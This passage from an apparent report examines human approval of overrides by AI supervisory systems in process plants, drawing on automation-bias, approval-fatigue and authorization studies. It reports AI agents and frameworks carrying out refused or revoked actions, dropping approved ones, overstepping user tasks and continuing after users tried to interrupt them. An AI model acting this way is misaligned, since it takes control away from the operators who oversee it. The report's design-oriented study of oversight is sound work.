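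Whether an action helps also depends on the fault, even when the action sounds cautious. Alhazmi applied fixed responses to 64 simulated disturbances. A 25% production cut kept the plant running in every scenario where it lost a feed, but in only 9% of scenarios where the feed changed composition, no better than doing nothing. After a feed loss, extra reactor cooling kept the plant running in 70% of scenarios, compared with 80% for doing nothing, although with about ten scenarios in the group that is a difference of one. Permission to act first should therefore name the fault as well as the action. The column's signed document does this indirectly, through its conditions on the cooling valve and the pressure.

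### Unfamiliar situations

In an unfamiliar situation, the system's action is more likely to be wrong, and nobody knows how much more likely. Engineers cannot have assessed the situation in advance, so a standing permission that happens to cover it deserves little trust. The operator may not understand the situation either, which makes asking for approval less useful even though it seems most necessary then.

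Waiting can improve the diagnosis. Alhazmi's main AI model identified the right cause at its first attempt in 10 of 39 runs, but its final diagnosis was right in 26. An operator sent an approval request with the first diagnosis would have seen the wrong explanation about three times in four. The AI models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the plant needed no help, though only one of those interventions caused a trip. When an upset is unfamiliar and hours remain, the supervisor should report its observations to the operator and reassess the plant before proposing an override.

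### Holding the plant while someone decides

A holding action is a permitted step that keeps the plant safe, or at least slows its decline, while people consider a larger step. For example, the column's supervisory system is allowed to cut the feed to 60% of normal. Suppose this slows the pressure rise from 0.02 to 0.005 bar a minute. The cooling failure remains, but the operator now has 16 minutes instead of 4 to decide whether to go further.

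Alhazmi's supervisor has several ready-made procedures of this kind, including production cuts of 25% and 50% and a "park" at the lowest stable rate. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose a similar sequence for autonomous systems in general. Crossing a warning threshold narrows what the system may do, and a persistent breach returns it to a conservative policy. If a high-risk state is sustained, the system needs human authorisation before it commits to anything. A more sensitive warning threshold catches more problems but also gives people more false alarms to review.

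Holding reduces production and can use up other reserves, such as the free space in a tank that receives the surplus. Engineers therefore need to set a time limit for the hold and specify what the plant does when it expires. The column, for example, would go to standby.

### A model with invented numbers

These considerations often conflict, and a small model shows how they trade off. It is illustrative only. It compares asking first with acting first and reporting later, using six quantities:

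- q is the chance that the override is wrong.
- H is the harm a wrong override does.
- d is the chance that the approver catches the error.
- r is the share of the harm that later review can undo.
- D is the loss from delaying a correct override.
- c is the extra cost of asking first.

If the system acts first, its expected loss is the harm that review cannot undo, qH(1 − r). If it asks first, the errors that the approver misses cost qH(1 − d). Correct overrides also arrive late, which costs (1 − q)D, and asking costs c. Approval first therefore pays when

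qH(1 − r) > qH(1 − d) + (1 − q)D + c

Subtracting qH(1 − d) from both sides leaves

qH(d − r) > (1 − q)D + c

The right side is never negative, so by this comparison approval is worthwhile only if d exceeds r, however large the harm. This means the approver has to be better at stopping errors than the later review is at undoing them.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking data that software has read from financial documents. A human check is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the check. This is the inequality above with D and r set to zero. A control room needs both terms because the state of the plant keeps changing during the review.

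Suppose q is 0.1, H is $300,000 and c is $100. The table shows four cases. Its last column gives the cost of never making the override, an option the inequality leaves out. That cost is (1 − q) times the amount a correct override would have saved, and that amount is $20,000 in the first three cases and $50,000 in the last.

| Case | qH(d − r) | (1 − q)D + c | Loss if the system acts first | Loss if it asks first | Loss if it never overrides |
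|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.6, r = 0, D = $5,000 | $18,000 | $4,600 | $30,000 | $16,600 | $18,000 |
| d = 0.6, r = 0.5, D = $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,600 | $15,000 | $16,600 | $18,000 |
| d = 0.1, r = 0, D = $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,600 | $30,000 | $31,600 | $18,000 |
| d = 0.6, r = 0, D = $30,000 | $18,000 | $27,100 | $30,000 | $39,100 | $45,000 |

If the approver is fairly good and harm from an override can't be undone, the plant should require approval first. If later review can undo half the harm, acting first and reporting afterward becomes the slightly better option.

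The left side of the inequality is also $3,000 when the approver catches only one error in ten, but that alone does not justify acting first. Acting first still carries an expected loss of $30,000, and approval barely reduces it. The plant should either add another safeguard, such as an automatic check that lowers q, or ban the override.

In the last case, delay costs more than approval saves, so acting first is best. A holding action that brought D back down to $5,000 would make asking for approval worthwhile again. Trips are an extreme version of this case.

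### Where the model is too simple

Approvers also refuse correct overrides. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, count false alarms as well as misses, for both the person and the machine. Wrong refusals can be added to the model in the same way. In the first case above, suppose the approver wrongly refuses one correct override in ten, losing the $20,000 it would have saved. The expected loss from asking rises to $17,950, almost the same as with a ban. At one in five, it reaches $19,300, and the plant would do better to ban the override than to ask for approval.

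The model also treats approval and later review as alternatives, although a plant can have both. If review undoes the same share of the harm from errors that the approver missed, the left side becomes qHd(1 − r). In the second case that is $9,000 instead of $3,000, so the plant should ask first and review afterwards, and d no longer has to exceed r. But a reviewer may miss the same errors as the approver, particularly if both look at the same screen. If review undoes none of the harm from those errors, the original result stands. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, and the same would apply to a reviewer who starts from the operator's approval.

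Nobody knows q exactly, but the decision may not need much precision. In the first case, asking first is better than acting first whenever q is above about 2.8%, so the choice is the same whether q is 5% or 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below 2.8% is much harder, because it would take more than a hundred consecutive correct overrides, or about nine years at one a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as AI agents demonstrate their reliability. That suits a cooling system that makes 288 decisions a day, but if overrides are rare, the plant or the AI model will probably change before there are enough of them to demonstrate reliability.

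The burden of asking for approval also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a queue of work, where time spent on one item delays all the others, so items that look safe enough are not worth checking. During a plant upset, the tenth request in five minutes will be far more burdensome than the first. *Data Governance* supports the opposite conclusion.

The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. Because of this spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when a single error costs less than a single review. In the book's example, where the expected harm is a third of the review cost, reviewing about a fifth of the actions minimizes the total cost.

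The model works least well when the possible harm is catastrophic. An override with one chance in 10,000 of causing a $300 million accident has the same qH as the examples above, yet few people would treat it the same way. Dai and colleagues call expected performance "a weak guide" where rare failures account for most of the cost to society. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) offers a partial remedy for AI agents, which requires the expected loss to stay below one limit and the probability of a large loss to stay below another. The second limit can block an action even when its expected loss is acceptable.

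Requiring approval does not reliably prevent irreversible harm. An approver who catches 60% of errors lets 40% through, and no later review can reverse an explosion. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that in finance, too, neither review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. For a plant, prevention means giving the supervisory system no command that could disable a trip, even with approval.

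Expected loss also leaves out who bears the risk and who is accountable for it. The company gains when a standby is avoided, but the crew beside the column face the danger. Ghanem argues that people must own the specification, answer for the system and be able to stop it, but that none of this requires them to approve individual actions. If so, accountability requires a named person to be responsible for every standing permission. It does not justify asking an operator to approve an override that they have no time or information to judge, because their approval would give the plant someone to blame without making it safer.

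### Schemes that sort actions into tiers

Several recent schemes use considerations like these to define tiers. Most come from office software and cyber security, so their categories need testing against conditions in a plant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three tiers, and the middle one includes a short cancellation window. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) also use three tiers in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, but have not yet tested their design. The table compares these two schemes with those of Waghmare and Sufi and of Ghanem.

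| Scheme | Act, then report or log | Veto window or standing permission | Approve each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | People can restore the previous state exactly | A further action can compensate at a known cost, within a pre-approved budget | Recovery is hard, or the action changes a physical state |
| Ghanem | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, an independent check and little exposure to attackers | Too urgent for review, but reversible or independently checkable | High consequence or hard to reverse, with time for review |
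| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Low-risk, reversible and routine | Medium risk, with about 30 seconds to cancel | High-risk, irreversible or costly |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Reversible information-gathering and triage | None | Medium impact needs a countersignature; severe or hard-to-reverse actions need a named approval with reasons |

The first scheme is too coarse for a plant as it stands, because every valve movement changes a physical state and the Yokkaichi controller would have to request approval before each one. Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation lower an action's class if it documents why, but a plant would have to do so constantly. They also have a class for irreversible actions, which the system may never take on its own authority.

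Only Ghanem's scheme explicitly accounts for how long a review takes, and it gives the most useful answer for the column. Raising the pressure limit has serious consequences and is hard to reverse, so it requires approval. But the operator needs five minutes to review it and has only four, so the scheme rules out this override. If the system first cuts the feed to 60%, the operator has 16 minutes and approval becomes possible. None of the four schemes has a criterion for whether an action moves the plant towards a safe state, and a plant that adopts any of them should add one.

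Evidence that sorting helps comes mainly from simulation. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI agents taking 20 actions per run. Its method weighs the chance of failure, the consequence and the resources each safeguard needs, and uses reversibility to decide which safeguards are available. Seriously harmful errors occurred in 7.0% of runs with this method, compared with 15.5% when the only safeguard was an extra automatic check and the amount of computing was the same. A simpler rule, which ranked actions by chance of failure times consequence, did slightly better at 5.8% but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of errors, far more than the 60% in the invented example, so these figures are little guide to how well approval would work in a control room.

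Finer sorting doesn't necessarily reduce approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their scheme would have triggered 1,904 requests, against 1,895 for a crude rule that required approval before any change. The scheme's ratings are also uncertain. One of the two authors, working with AI suggestions, reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75, mostly choosing a stricter class for the rest.

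*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them by reflex. It proposes fixed lists of forbidden and permitted actions, so that only the remaining actions need a person's approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn its approval thresholds from users and stop asking about actions they always approve. This would be dangerous in a control room, because the system would stop asking an operator who approves everything without looking.

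## Whether operators can judge what they are asked to approve

Asking an operator first prevents harm only if the operator would stop a bad override. To do that, the operator must notice the request, understand it, foresee the override's effect on the plant, have time for all this, and be willing to refuse. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, about the share of errors that the approver caught in the earlier expected-loss example. Real failures would cluster, because an operator who is short of time also understands less. Clustering raises the overall chance that all five conditions hold, but it concentrates the misses in fast, busy upsets, when a system is most likely to propose an override.

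### Noticing and understanding the request

Getting the operator's attention is the easiest part of asking for approval. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, and concluded that plants need automatic audible alarms. Software can also sound a tone for an approval request, but the request then competes with every other alarm in the room.

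Getting operators to take in the content is harder. Some plants make them keep a log to hold their attention on a steady process, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Even a careful reader may not find the important fact in an approval request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out office tasks in many steps. In one task, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file. Some steps later, it asked permission to send that file to the auditor, and nothing in the request itself looked wrong.

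Volunteers who saw a plain description of the next action approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. Those who also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. A fourth display combined the same facts into a statement of the overall consequence, and approvals fell to 24.2%, although this further drop could be due to chance. With the fuller displays, the median decision took 33 to 39 seconds instead of 16, and people refused slightly more of the legitimate actions.

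For the invented distillation column, a plain request would read "Raise pressure limit to 1.25 bar?" A better one would also show the reflux drum level and what the system has already changed. In the Alhazmi run where five permitted changes together tripped the plant, an operator who saw only the fifth would have had little reason to refuse it. Uninformative requests also occur outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents working on people's files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

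A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen on which people check an AI agent's work. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the old design, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

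### Automation bias in a simulated life-support plant

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran the experiment that comes closest to an approval request in a process plant, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a valve or sensor failed. The student then had to find the cause and order the right repair.

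Fourteen students worked unaided. The other 42 had software that diagnosed the fault and came in three versions. One gave only the diagnosis, another added a list of steps to take, and the most automated one carried out the steps once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. This last version used case-by-case approval. The researchers warned the students that the software was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis, which for most faults meant opening two to four readings.

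After 18 correct diagnoses, the software gave a wrong one. Six of the 14 students with the diagnosis-only version followed it, as did seven of the 14 who also got a list of steps and five of the 14 who had to give approval. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The students could interpret the available evidence, but many stopped doing so once the software had offered an answer.

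Of the 18 students who followed the software's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the software was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down.

Manzey and colleagues then tested 88 more students on the approval version and stopped the simulation as soon as each had responded to a wrong diagnosis. Eleven had accepted it, six of them after leaving out a necessary check. The other five had looked at everything, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and approved it anyway.

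A plant might try to enforce a proper review by locking the "approve" button until the operator has opened the relevant screens. That would have helped the six who skipped a check but not the other five, whose approvals would then have looked well considered in the record.

Experiencing a failure helped much more. Half of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 4.5% of them accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others. Their trust in the software slowly rose again over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. Seeing 20 correct diagnoses rather than five before the final wrong one made no clear difference.

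The software still improved the students' diagnoses. In the first experiment, unaided students got about 91% of the ordinary faults right at the first attempt, and aided students got nearly all of them right. Over all 19 faults, unaided students made roughly 1.7 wrong diagnoses each, and aided students made roughly 0.4. But the software also made the students poor at catching its errors. That matters more for an approval requirement, because the approver is there to catch those errors.

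One remedy is to have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the system's. The unaided group's result suggests that this would work, but it takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decision themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. An independent diagnosis therefore suits an upset that develops over hours better than one that leaves operators four minutes.

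### Foreseeing the effects, with a deadline

Experienced professionals have similar trouble judging proposed actions. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction combined incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

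The pilots often missed the conflict and so let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing when the automation carried out an instruction badly, and were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation, combined with the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

An approval request on the column could fail in the same way. An operator who agrees to cut the feed to 40% may be thinking only of the feed, but the system will also reduce the steam. If it changes the return flow from the reflux drum too, the operator has approved something they never considered. A request should therefore list every change the system will make, including those that seem too routine to mention.

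To predict the effects, an operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a process by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act quickly on an automated plant lacks this knowledge and must decide on minimal information. Automatic control can also hide the early signs of trouble by compensating for them. As the column's cooling deteriorates, the pressure loop gradually opens the cooling valve to hold the pressure at 1.00 bar. The operator sees a steady pressure until the valve is fully open, and the request arrives a couple of minutes later.

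Extra time would help only if operators spent it on the readings that matter. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down because something looked odd, and a longer deadline might have done little to help those who noticed nothing.

Time pressure made the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study worse at giving consent. The 206 airline pilots in the survey mentioned earlier therefore had good reason to favour consent less when time was short. More than three-quarters of the surveyed pilots said automation had surprised them at some point.

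### Willingness to refuse

An operator may understand a request and still approve it out of habit. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before it runs a command. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

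Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably lowered the refusal rate throughout. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because they did not change during a session. Some of the decline may still come from differences between testers, since those who clicked through quickly could reach 50 prompts sooner.

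In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people evidently do refuse when asked about a whole course of action. A plant could therefore ask operators once to approve "40% feed for up to 30 minutes" instead of asking about each setpoint change.

Pressure to get the job done, like habit, encourages people to approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery deadlines rather than growing trust. In 80 of the 290 reports on AI agents and files, users had switched approval off altogether, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

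Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

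People who decided on every action approved 40% of the seven oversteps. Those who saw only the ten screened actions approved 46%. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved 67% of the oversteps the assistant asked about. Of the 35 people in that group, 33 approved at least one overstep. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

The third group's figure should be read with some caution, because its members saw only the actions their own rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. But the result suggests a risk for plants that grant standing permissions. Operators may assume that any action still sent to them for approval has already passed some filter, and so approve it more readily.

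Approval fatigue should matter less for overrides than for coding commands if a plant sees one override a month. The larger obstacle there is that an operator who refuses to raise the column's pressure limit causes a standby that everyone can see the next morning, while nobody can see the accident the refusal may have prevented. Operators may therefore doubt whether they are free to refuse, just as those in Yokkaichi telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI controller. Managers can reduce this doubt by stating in writing that they will not hold lost production against anyone who refuses an override in good faith.

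### If the system also does the work

Approval might work better when the operator has nothing else to do. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three kinds of support for people managing a spacecraft's simulated atmosphere. One was a computerised guide to fault-finding, another diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and the most automated one diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery itself, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In a tenth of the trials, the support failed completely and people had to find the fault alone.

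Lorenz and colleagues unexpectedly found that when the support failed, fault-finding slowed down more for people used to advice than for people whose system had been doing the recovery for them. The second group had not had to enter the recovery steps by hand and had used the free time to study the faults.

Manzey and colleagues, who used a later version of the same simulation, doubt that the comparison was free of confounding factors. In the most automated condition, the system waited a fixed time for a veto before acting, so the groups were not under the same time pressure. People also improved a great deal with practice, which makes the differences between conditions harder to see.

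Their own experiment replaced the fixed wait with a button. Students whose system did the repair work confirmed its diagnosis after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, and they skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults. People seem to put the saved effort into checking when a quick answer gains them nothing, and otherwise answer sooner. If so, a plant with time to spare should keep the "approve" button inactive for a minute or two. Neither experiment tested this directly. Lorenz and colleagues also measured how well people managed without the support. That is a different skill from noticing that the support is wrong.

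### Stepping in after the system has acted

If approvers miss this much, a plant could let the system act and have the operator intervene when an override goes badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for this kind of supervision on the grounds that people who review only an AI agent's finished work do not reliably catch its errors. But experienced people find it hard to decide when to step in.

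Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers stepped in only for exceptions. They presented four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher with an imagined incident under the proposed rules. An aircraft in crossing traffic had lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after it began to climb.

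One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and waste airspace. They then considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre beforehand, but the messages would have swamped the controllers. They also considered directing only the nearest aircraft, but mixing directed and free traffic in the same airspace seemed dangerous. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one of them asked whether they had to do anything at all.

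Dekker and Woods concluded that such supervisors have too little evidence early on to justify taking control away from others, and that by the time they have enough, the situation has deteriorated and they can do little to help. Experience doesn't solve the problem, because an early intervention destroys the evidence of whether it was needed. The study was small and exploratory, with a static radar picture and no time limit, but real deadlines would be unlikely to make the decision easier.

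An older case from industry supports them. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants at Hoogovens, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. They did not know how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one, so they often let problems escalate.

The column's operator would face the same dilemma after the system had raised the pressure limit. Restoring the old limit early may sacrifice production unnecessarily, because the pressure might have settled anyway. Once the pressure is well past the old limit, the need to intervene is clear, but the operator can then do so only by shutting off the feed. An alarm would only shift the decision about when to intervene from the operator to the engineer who sets the alarm. Dekker and Woods recommend that the system continuously report how much correction it is applying to keep the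 process on target. For the column, that would mean alerting the operator when the cooling valve reaches 80% open and again at 90%, before any limit is near.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from incidents involving AI agents, reports that users had a late opportunity to intervene, or none, in 54 of 60 cases. In 17 of 42 cases, the interaction continued after users had tried to interrupt it. Because the taxonomy draws on cases that went wrong, these figures don't measure how often intervention fails in general.

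### Lost skill

Late intervention also requires an operator who can still run the plant by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may be a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over because of a fault, which requires more skill than normal running.

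Diagnosis suffers too, because people retain their knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The same problem may eventually arise at Yokkaichi. The operators who first supervised its AI controller had run the column by hand, but someone hired since the controller took over may never have done so.

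Manzey and colleagues saw a hint of this loss within a single afternoon. When all the aided students went back to working by hand, those whose software had carried out the repairs kept the oxygen in range slightly less well than they had at the start, while the others had improved. They could still diagnose faults as well as before. The effect was weak, and the researchers suspect it would be stronger after months or years of automation.

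Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that was not possible, training them regularly on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. The last of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators the least practice.

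### From cockpits and student laboratories to control rooms

Where the experiments measured how often people stopped a wrong proposal, the results vary enormously.

| Study | Who decided | What was wrong | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 14 students with the approval version | One diagnosis, after 18 correct ones | 64% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 students who had not seen the software fail | One diagnosis, after 5 or 20 correct ones | 80% |
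| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 students who had seen it fail | The same | 95% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a plain prompt | Actions that broke the user's instruction | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers who saw the consequence | The same | 76% |
| Yan | 34 people who decided on every action | Actions beyond the task | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine ones | 14% |

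None of these percentages is reliable enough for a plant to use in its own calculations. The first two rows involve the same software and the same kind of student, but their rates differ by 16 percentage points. The first group had only 14 people, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

Control-room operators may do better or worse than these participants. They have years of experience, colleagues to consult and a personal interest in not being hurt. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also gives some reason to expect better results from trained staff, because it found participants from the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public. But the readings in Manzey and colleagues' simulation unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and readings in a real plant are seldom so clear. The pilots were professionals, but they had to decide during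 a descent, so their results apply better to an upset lasting minutes than to one lasting hours.

Researchers disagree about whether laboratory findings on automation hold in control rooms. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested four levels of automation on a simulated chemical plant simple enough for psychology students to run. More automation improved results in normal operation, but people understood the situation less well and handled faults worse. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported no such trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested for it. In *Levels of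 automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the existing data are suitable for designing complex workplaces. The dispute is about how much to automate, so settling it would not show how often a particular plant's operators refuse a wrong override.

A plant with a training simulator could test its operators' judgment by mixing wrong override proposals with correct ones and counting how many of each its crews refuse. The correct ones are needed because a crew that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, ran three large control-room experiments with novices and then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. The test would also give operators the experience of automation failing, which made the students studied by Manzey and colleagues much more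 careful. It should be run on the simulator because Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a live system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often. It would need many proposals, since the true rate for a crew that stops 12 of 20 wrong ones could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

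## Whether the software carries out the operator's decision

Even a good decision has no effect unless the software carries it out. During the six months when operators at Yokkaichi typed each accepted recommendation into the control system themselves, this was not a concern, because approving an action and carrying it out were the same act. Once software carries out approved overrides, it can act after a refusal, fail to act after an approval, or do something the operator never agreed to.

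Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, describe the same shift in programming. The person who approved a change to shared code used to hold the login needed to make it. Now an AI agent may hold the login while the person reviews the code elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without their approval. Logging the approval does not prevent this. An entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the code Alice saw, and nothing forces the agent to check the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the login to a separate component, which acts only if the approval matches the pending action. On the invented distillation column, only such a component could change the pressure limit, and the supervisory system could only send it requests.

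### Two obligations

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define two obligations that testers can measure separately. The first is that no refused action may take effect after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. The second is that the system must complete every approved action within a set time, provided that the action is still possible and its conditions still hold. At any moment, the outstanding work is

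pending actions = actions approved in the latest decision − actions confirmed complete

The formula uses the latest decision because an operator may withdraw or narrow an approval. If an operator approves one action and refuses another, both obligations apply at the same time.

A test that checks only whether software obeys refusals, or only whether it completes approved work, is easy to pass. In 100 of Deng and colleagues' test cases, a program that never acted respected every refusal but completed no approved work, while one that always acted completed all the approved work but violated every refusal. In a control room, an unfinished approval may be harder to notice than a disobeyed refusal. For example, an operator who has approved a feed cut may turn to a failing pump, believing that the feed is already falling.

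### Where decisions got lost

Deng and colleagues looked for failures in three places: the AI model that chooses the action, the framework that pauses the agent for approval and then resumes it, and the workflow that routes the answer to the next step. They judged each run by what happened to the orders, payments or messages, not by the model's account of it. The tests used retail, banking and office tasks, not industrial plants. The researchers chose many of the cases because they were likely to expose faults, so the failure rates do not show how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Control-room software could still have the same kinds of fault.

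Three models each ran 100 retail cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, once with an approval and once with a refusal. None carried out a refused action in the 300 runs, though with only 100 runs per model, each one's true rate could be as high as 3.7%. The models left seven of the 300 approved actions unfinished. In one case, a model cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. In another, the same model stopped to disclose a price difference, which is a reasonable cause for delay. Of 3,300 further approved actions, 68 were left unfinished. Restating exactly what the user had approved raised one model's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but this could be due to chance.

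The frameworks failed to carry out far more approved actions. Deng and colleagues tested them with saved proposals, so the models' choices could not cause the failures. CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it correctly blocked all 672 refused actions. When it resumed, it still had the approval and the business data, but the approved step was missing from its task list. After Deng and colleagues repaired that list, all 672 approved actions went through. The 672 runs repeat 42 proposals under different conditions, so the 336 failures are not independent and point to a reproducible fault in how the framework resumes work.

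Google's agent framework also lost work when a user approved two cancellations in one reply. It carried out only one, in all three tasks and with all three models, but carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. An operator on the column might likewise approve cuts in feed and steam together. If the software made only the feed cut, the column would keep boiling at the old rate with less liquid coming in. Two other frameworks completed the approved work in comparable tests, so pausing for approval need not cause such losses.

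Deng and colleagues examined 100 public workflows built with n8n, a tool that links applications into automatic sequences. They could fairly compare an approval with a refusal in 59 of the workflows, and four of those carried out the action after a refusal. Three of the four never checked the person's answer. One sent a customer a reply, one queued a video for production and one published a social-media post. The fourth took its rejection path, but that path set the status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for its presence would have passed them. A plant should therefore test its approval software by refusing requests as well as approving them, and check what the equipment does each time.

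### Approvals that outlast their conditions

Approved actions can also go ahead when they no longer should. In four banking cases, a user approved a transfer on condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, so the transfer would breach the reserve. Agno, the framework tested, still made the transfer in all four cases with each of three models, although Deng and colleagues had to adapt the set-up for two of the models. In a related test, the user withdrew one transfer and approved another, but Agno executed the first before it processed the new message. A "withdraw" button in a control room must therefore cancel the pending action directly.

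*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports similar faults in commercial software. Of 17 security advisories for three AI agent products, 12 concerned approvals that did not cover the action the agent took. The other five concerned approvals that stayed in force after the facts behind them had changed, for example when someone rewrote an approved script. The developers have since fixed all 17. In a separate experiment, agents tried to publish code after the approval had been revoked. All 12 attempts succeeded when the publishing service checked only whether the destination had changed, and none succeeded when it also checked the approval.

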